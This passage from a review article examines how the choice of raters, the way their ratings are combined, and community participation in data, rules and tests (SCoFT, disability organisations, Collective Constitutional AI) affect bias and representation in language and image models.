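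The researchers then trained pairs of models on equal numbers of ratings from two contrasting groups. They did this with seven language models, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the results for toxicity, from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as absent or present.

| Groups compared | What GPT-4o-mini scored | Difference between the models |
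|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

The differences were statistically significant but small, and training on ratings of one quality had no clear effect on the other. They show that the choice of raters can change a model's behaviour, but not that feedback from white or liberal participants is better, even though the paper calls the higher scores improvements. GPT-4o-mini's scores were the only measure of emotional awareness, and two experts checked them on just 50 answers. A panel of Black participants might well have found the model trained on Black participants' ratings more emotionally aware.

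#### What happened when the disagreement stayed

In another experiment, the team trained models on everybody's toxicity ratings but combined the ratings in five different ways. The third column compares the models trained each way with the same models before this training.

| How the team combined the ratings | Ratings left to learn from | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
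| Averaged each answer's ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Took the majority rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Kept one person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous ratings | Roughly 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters is useful information and that discarding it makes a model less safe.

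The comparison supports part of that conclusion. Keeping every rating also gives the model about three times as many ratings to learn from, but that can't be the whole explanation, because averaging leaves no more ratings than majority voting and worked almost as well as keeping everything. Yet averaging also erases the disagreement, since an answer rated 1, 3 and 5 by three people gets the same score as an answer that all three rate 3.

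Majority voting was probably a weak baseline in this setting. With about three raters and a five-point scale, all three can easily give different ratings, in which case the team chose one at random. The benefit may therefore have come mainly from less random labels rather than from preserving minority views. The poor result for unanimous ratings is also unsurprising, since requiring unanimity removed about 85% of the answers.

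Finer rating scales also reduced toxicity more. A five-point scale reduced it by 0.242, a three-point scale by 0.225 and a yes-or-no scale by 0.198. The training method made a larger difference. In models trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness at once, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while a method that scores several sampled answers against one another reduced it by only 0.020.

These results all concern the tone of answers, and the team didn't measure which groups the models wrote about. It also didn't compare a mixed panel with a uniform one, since each model in the group experiment was trained on feedback from a single group.

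### Whose answers to buy

Human ratings are expensive, so developers increasingly use a language model to predict what people would choose, paying for human answers only where they expect the predictions to be wrong. The predictions are less accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whose answers to buy with a limited budget.

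The method gives each person a score, u, for how well the training data represent their preferences. It is 1 minus the average squared error of the predictions, and a real answer has no error. The scores then combine into one measure of welfare:

welfare = sum over people of w × (u + 0.5)^ρ / ρ

The weight w is larger for people the developer wants to favor. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how much extra priority goes to people whose preferences the data represent badly. They get no extra priority when ρ is 1, and more as ρ decreases. When ρ is 0, a logarithm replaces the power.

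At each step, the method collects the answer that should raise welfare most. Suppose two people have equal weights and a real answer from either would remove the same amount of error, but the first has a score of 0.75 and the second 0.90. With a ρ of −5, the first person's answer should raise welfare (1.40 / 1.25)^6 times as much as the second's, or almost twice as much.

The same kind of formula, without the added 0.5 and with u as a rater's satisfaction, links the three rules for the hundred raters. Setting ρ to 1 produces X every time, and setting it to 0 produces the 80:20 split. A ρ of −5 gives about 56% X, and lower values approach an even split. A developer can therefore choose a result between those of the rules by adjusting ρ.

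The team tested the method on sets of personas, which are invented people with computer-generated preferences, collecting "real" answers for 20% of the comparisons. The favored group was a random tenth of the personas, and the developer's priority setting doubled that group's weight and lowered ρ from 1 to −5. The table gives the scores, multiplied by 100, for a set of African personas.

| What the data contain | Everyone | Worst-represented tenth | Favored tenth |
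|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| 20% real answers, chosen at random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| 20% chosen by the method, no priorities | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| 20% chosen by the method, with priorities | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Favoring a group did little harm to everyone else in this test. But when the team doubled the group's weight without lowering ρ, the favored tenth took more than a third of the budget, and the rest of the population did worse.

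The researchers then trained language models on the data. With the priorities, buying 20% of the answers gave 75% to 86% of the improvement in average accuracy expected from buying all of them. The best rival method gave 50% to 59%.

But the choice of which group to favor had almost no effect after training, and it mattered less than buying the most informative answers. In the two collections where the team compared four settings, results for people whose answers had been available for purchase differed by at most 0.13 percentage points, whether the team looked at everyone, the worst-represented group or the favored group.

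Because the personas are invented, the results are limited evidence about real minorities. Predictions might systematically miss the shared outlook of a real group that is scarce in the training data, but a random tenth of personas has no such outlook. The method also takes the candidates as given. It can show that a person's answers are worth collecting, but if every pair shows two men, those answers will contain no information about women.

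### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained two identical image generators, one on votes from a varied panel and the other on votes from a uniform panel, and then counted who appears in their pictures. Ali and colleagues trained language models on different groups' ratings but measured tone. Cai and colleagues changed who appeared in generated videos by relabelling the winners of millions of pairs, but raters did not choose the new winners. T-DIG improved the variety of whole sets, but only when a user asked for variety.

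The experiment would be feasible. Both panels would judge the same pairs of pictures, each pair showing a man and a woman doing the same job, drawn equally well. If one panel chose the woman 50% of the time and the other 53.5%, a test would need about 3,200 votes from each panel to detect the difference reliably, and more if each person's votes tended to go the same way. A generator that draws men 90% of the time would have to make nearly 18,000 random pairs to produce 3,200 with one man and one woman, so it would be better to build the pairs deliberately.

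The researchers would then train two copies of the generator with the same settings and count the people in several hundred pictures for each job. They would also train a third copy on the varied panel's choices between whole sets of pictures, to test whether changing the question has more effect than changing the panel.

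## Communities as authors of data, rules and tests

When people rate outputs, the developer has already chosen the question and the options. Some projects let people decide what counts as a fault, which pictures a model learns from, how to test it, or which rules it should follow.

### Faults that a count misses

In *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) treated South Asian participants as the experts on how image generators portray their cultures. They concluded that the generators can reproduce an outsider's view of South Asia and linked these faults to the exclusion that participants already faced. Counting the South Asian people in the images would miss this problem, because a picture could show only South Asian people and still reflect a tourist's idea of the place.

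*They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports on eight focus groups with 25 disabled people. The image generators kept producing the same reductive portrayal of each disability, and participants had to work hard on their prompts to get varied results. Many pictures showed disabled people as sad, lonely or inactive, or made the equipment more prominent than the person. A tester who only counted wheelchairs would have recorded these pictures as including disabled people.

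Twenty-five people can establish that a fault exists, but not how common it is. Participants could only describe faults and suggest remedies, which a developer was free to ignore. The models in both studies are now outdated. Later work has given participants a larger part in designing the tests. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes an evaluation in which people with disabilities and health conditions helped write the prompts. They found stereotypes and tokenistic pictures, and that the disabled people shown were white by default. In *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*, Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the tools people use to judge such pictures.

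### Showing the public what a model draws

Ding and colleagues made their composite portraits for people who would never read an audit. For each portrait, software finds the face in every picture generated for a prompt, discards faces that are turned or tilted, and lines up the eyes. It then gives each pixel the median colour across the remaining pictures. The portraits for labels such as "felon" and "refugee" had darker skin than those for white-collar jobs.

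To test the portraits, the researchers recruited 291 Americans, chosen to match the population by gender, age, race and politics. Each person saw either all 40 portraits or a table with the gender split and average skin tone for each prompt. Both groups then judged whether broad categories of people, such as criminals or white-collar workers, leaned towards one gender or skin tone.

Both groups noticed similar skews, but people spent an average of 56 seconds on the portraits and 83 on the table. Those who saw the table rated their format slightly higher for clarity (4.11 out of 5, against 3.87) and for informing the public (3.93 against 3.66), though neither difference met the study's strict threshold for significance. Overall, agreement that AI treats groups equally fell from 3.39 to 2.64 immediately after viewing. No group judged the categories without seeing results, so some participants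 may have reported what they already believed about AI.

Republicans who saw the portraits were more concerned about the patterns than Republicans who saw the table (3.90 versus 3.02). This difference may be due to chance, because the researchers ran 114 tests for differences of this kind and only two met their 1% threshold, when chance alone would produce about one. The result would be useful if it holds up, because Republicans were otherwise the least concerned group.

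A median face also hides variety. The portrait of a doctor might look much the same whether 60% or 91% of the doctors were men, so it can't replace the table. Ding and colleagues warn that a portrait shared without explanation could reinforce the stereotype it was meant to expose.

### Pictures chosen by people from the culture

In *SCoFT*, Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024) let people choose the pictures an image generator learned from. For each of five countries (China, India, Korea, Mexico and Nigeria), they recruited at least five people who had lived there for five years or more. Each person supplied 20 to 30 captioned pictures, from the web or their own photographs, of subjects such as food, buildings, clothing and festivals. This produced 134 to 189 pictures per country.

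A model trained on so few pictures may simply learn to copy them. The team therefore trained a separate version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for each country in the following way:

1. The model learns in the usual way, by removing noise from the chosen pictures with the help of the contributors' captions.
2. A penalty discourages copying. It keeps the model's predictions for the detailed caption close to its predictions for plainer, machine-written captions of the same picture.
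3. Every ten rounds, the model turns the noisy picture into a finished one.
4. The original, untrained model draws the same layout from a plain caption with words such as "in Korea" added. These pictures show what the model already assumes about the country, and they serve as examples to avoid.
5. The program compares the new picture with both the contributor's picture and the original model's pictures.

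The last step uses this loss:

loss = max(distance to the contributor's picture − λ × distance to the original model's picture + m, 0)

Distance means difference in content, such as objects and shapes, with less weight on exact colours. The number λ sets how strongly training pushes the model away from the original model's pictures, and m is a safety margin. Suppose λ is 1 and m is 0.1. A picture at a distance of 0.5 from the contributor's and 0.3 from the original model's gives a loss of 0.3, so training pushes it towards the contributor's. Once the two distances have swapped, the loss is zero and training stops pushing it.

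Fifty-one people with at least five years' experience of one of the countries then ranked pictures from four versions of the model, without knowing which version made each picture. The table gives the average ranks, where 1 is best and 4 is worst.

| Version | Represents the culture | Avoids stereotypes | Avoids offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 3.07 | 2.98 | 3.07 |
| Trained on the chosen pictures, with the copying penalty | 2.56 | 2.66 | 2.59 |
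| Also compared with the chosen pictures | 2.35 | 2.34 | 2.30 |
| Also compared with the original model's pictures | 1.84 | 1.91 | 1.78 |

The chosen pictures helped even without the comparisons. People found the second version less offensive than the original 63% of the time. However, the automatic CLIPScore fell from 0.813 for the original to 0.799 for the fourth version. A developer who relied on that score would have rejected the version that people from these countries preferred.

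About five contributors can hardly represent India or Nigeria, and Liu and colleagues say the pictures need more checking. The rankings partly address this concern, because people in all five countries preferred the trained versions to the original. Indian participants ranked the third version first under one way of combining the answers, while participants in the other four countries ranked the fourth first. The researchers also acknowledge that the method is designed to find a single consensus and can treat a thoughtful minority view as random noise.

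SCoFT mainly improves pictures when the prompt names a country. For "a photo of a person", the team shows examples that look more varied than the original model's, but it did not count who appeared. With a separate model for each country, a developer would also have to decide which one to use when the prompt doesn't name a country.

### Organisations that define good representation

In *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, a Microsoft team (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) went further and asked communities to define what a good picture of them would be. The team worked with three organisations for three months. A project lead at each one picked about ten pictures that represented the community well, developed themes from them, consulted members, and assembled about 400 photographs with a reason for choosing each.

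| Organisation | Size | Consulted on the themes | Missing from the consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan, people with vision impairments | Over 3,000 learners | 16 people at a workshop | Rural members, children and students |
| Kenyan, people of short stature | Over 600 members | More than 50 people in interviews | Older members |
| American, people with dwarfism | Over 7,500 members | Board members and committee chairs | LGBTQ members, the inclusion director, the young adults' coordinator |

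Their definitions covered much more than whether a disabled person was present. The lead for people with vision impairments wanted pictures of learners with their hands correctly placed on a Braille device, studying alongside sighted classmates. A generated picture of a teacher of short stature disappointed the lead of the second organisation because the woman looked like a child in uniform and her stepping stool was a kind that people fall off.

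The Kenyan workshop also exposed a disagreement within the community. Its participants all lived in Nairobi, and some feared that pictures of blind people in the countryside would reinforce stereotypes. They also recognised that leaving those pictures out would silence rural members. The lead proposed asking rural members. He had assumed there were no blind farmers, but he met many on later field trips and added farming to the collection.

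That is a good answer to the objection that a community has no single view, but it depended on the lead's willingness to travel and change his mind. No farmer attended the first workshop. Thieme and colleagues reply more generally that no consultation includes everyone and that an organisation's own members should decide whom to include. That approach works less well for members with little influence in their organisation, and the researchers acknowledge that the balance of power between organisations and members may vary.

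#### Pay and burden

Each lead spent three days a week on the work for three months, and the leads described balancing the collection across themes as slow and mentally tiring. Microsoft's contracts paid the organisations for their time, but the paper does not give the amounts, so outsiders can't judge whether the pay was fair. For comparison, Ding and colleagues paid participants a dollar for a survey of about five minutes, or roughly $12 an hour, and that work required no expertise.

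The leads said they enjoyed the work and were proud of the results. Thieme and colleagues suggest valuing the meaning people find in taking part above the hours it takes. That is a poor answer to a complaint about pay, since people can find work meaningful and still be underpaid.

Another objection is that the people whom a model misrepresents must look at offensive outputs to correct them. The Microsoft team tried to reduce this burden by asking for good examples instead of bad ones. Before showing generated pictures to the leads, the researchers removed those they judged offensive, such as blind people wearing blindfolds. The leads still brought up stereotypes, but they chose when to do so. The drawback is that software trained on the leads' ratings was trained on few of the worst pictures and may not recognise them.

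### One person's ratings as a test

Each lead then rated about 300 generated pictures from 1 to 5, and the team trained a separate scoring program on each lead's ratings. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* reports that the leads changed the researchers' original task, which was to compare pictures, as in ordinary preference training. The leads found it hard to say whether a picture that made an adult look like a child was better or worse than one that left out the disability, so they rated single pictures instead.

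The team tested the programs on prompts that the researchers had written separately. The table compares each method's scores with the lead's ratings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Scoring method | Kenyan, vision impairments | Kenyan, short stature | American, dwarfism |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| HPSv2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
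| LLaVAScore | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| The community's own scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.50 means that the program and the lead put two pictures in the same order about three times in four. With a tau of 0.02, HPSv2 did little better than chance. Training a generator to score well on HPSv2 would therefore probably not bring its pictures closer to what that Kenyan organisation wants. The advantage over LLaVAScore, a general program for checking pictures against prompts, was not statistically significant for any of the three communities.

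The team also used the programs as filters that discarded any picture scoring below 4. The filters let through 20% to 50% of the pictures that the leads considered bad, while the same language model without the training let through 95% to 100%. The filters also kept 69% to 90% of the good ones. A developer could add such a filter without retraining the generator.

One objection to using a single rater per community is that one person can't speak for thousands. The researchers reply that the leads rated as authorised representatives, after months of consultation, and did not simply record their own tastes. But the team tested each program against the same lead whose ratings had trained it, so the results show that software can learn a lead's judgement but not how many members share it. One lead's judgement also varied over time. When the lead for people with vision impairments rated some pictures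 again six months later, the two sets of ratings agreed at 0.54 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

### Public statements as training rules

Communities can also write the principles that developers use to train language models. In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, a model evaluates and revises answers according to a list of principles called a constitution, which replaces many of the judgements that human raters would otherwise make. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to write the constitution.

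They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The sample wasn't matched by race, because the survey company's tools didn't allow it, and the researchers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. The process then ran as follows:

1. Participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave, choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with.
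2. After 30 votes, participants could add statements of their own. In total they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything they couldn't train a model to do, which left 275.
4. Software sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted.
5. The researchers kept the statements with the broadest support across both groups, up to 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar statements and used the result to train a model.

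To measure support across groups in step 5, they multiplied the share of each group that agreed:

group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

Suppose group A has two thirds of the participants and group B has the rest, and two statements each have 86% support overall. The first has 86% support in both groups, so it scores 0.74 and passes the cut-off of about 0.72. The second has 98% support in group A and 62% in group B, so it scores 0.61 and fails.

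*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, and the scoring rule answers part of that objection. But the rule protects a minority only if the software recognises it as an opinion group. If 5% of each group rejected a statement and everyone else agreed, the statement would score 0.90 and pass easily, even if all the objectors belonged to the same ethnic minority. The researchers did not match the sample by race, so they could not be sure that such a minority was represented in proportion to its share of the population.

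Huang and colleagues compared the resulting model with one trained on Anthropic's constitution. The public's model showed less bias across nine social dimensions on BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer. The two models performed equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. When asked about contentious subjects, the public's model tended to reframe them positively, where the other model might refuse.

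So public input can reduce bias, at least on this test, without obviously making the model worse in other ways. But the comparison changed the whole list of principles at once, so we can't tell which ones made the difference. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely a model follows its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated whether such models follow particular principles. BBQ also measures only how a model chooses between people described in a question, not who appears in the stories it writes, so a model could improve on BBQ and still make every doctor in its stories a man.

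### Who keeps control

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI wrote and voted on the statements, but the researchers set the cut-off and decided which statements a model could learn. Thieme and colleagues cite a review which found that most AI projects use the people affected as consultants, often only once. People consulted this way can give their time and stories without being able to insist on anything.

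The three disability organisations had more control. They chose their themes, their photographs and the words for their communities, and the American lead contrasted this with being "very used to things being decided for us". People from all three co-authored the paper. But Microsoft's team designed the structure they worked within, suggested the number of themes and chose which generators to test.

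The organisations also wrote terms for the use of their photographs. In *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) interviewed the three leads about how their organisations make decisions, then gave them a set of licence clauses to adapt. The leads could specify permitted uses, restrict particular industries, and require safeguards and respectful portrayal. They had reason to be careful, because people have used image generators to create fake influencers with Down syndrome who sell sexual content.

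These licences give communities a formal say over their data, but the contracts had already asked the organisations to release the photographs publicly. Choksi and colleagues also report continuing worries about how anyone would detect or punish misuse. Nor can a licence oblige a company to use the photographs. Thieme and colleagues leave it to future work to show how the collections could improve an image generator.
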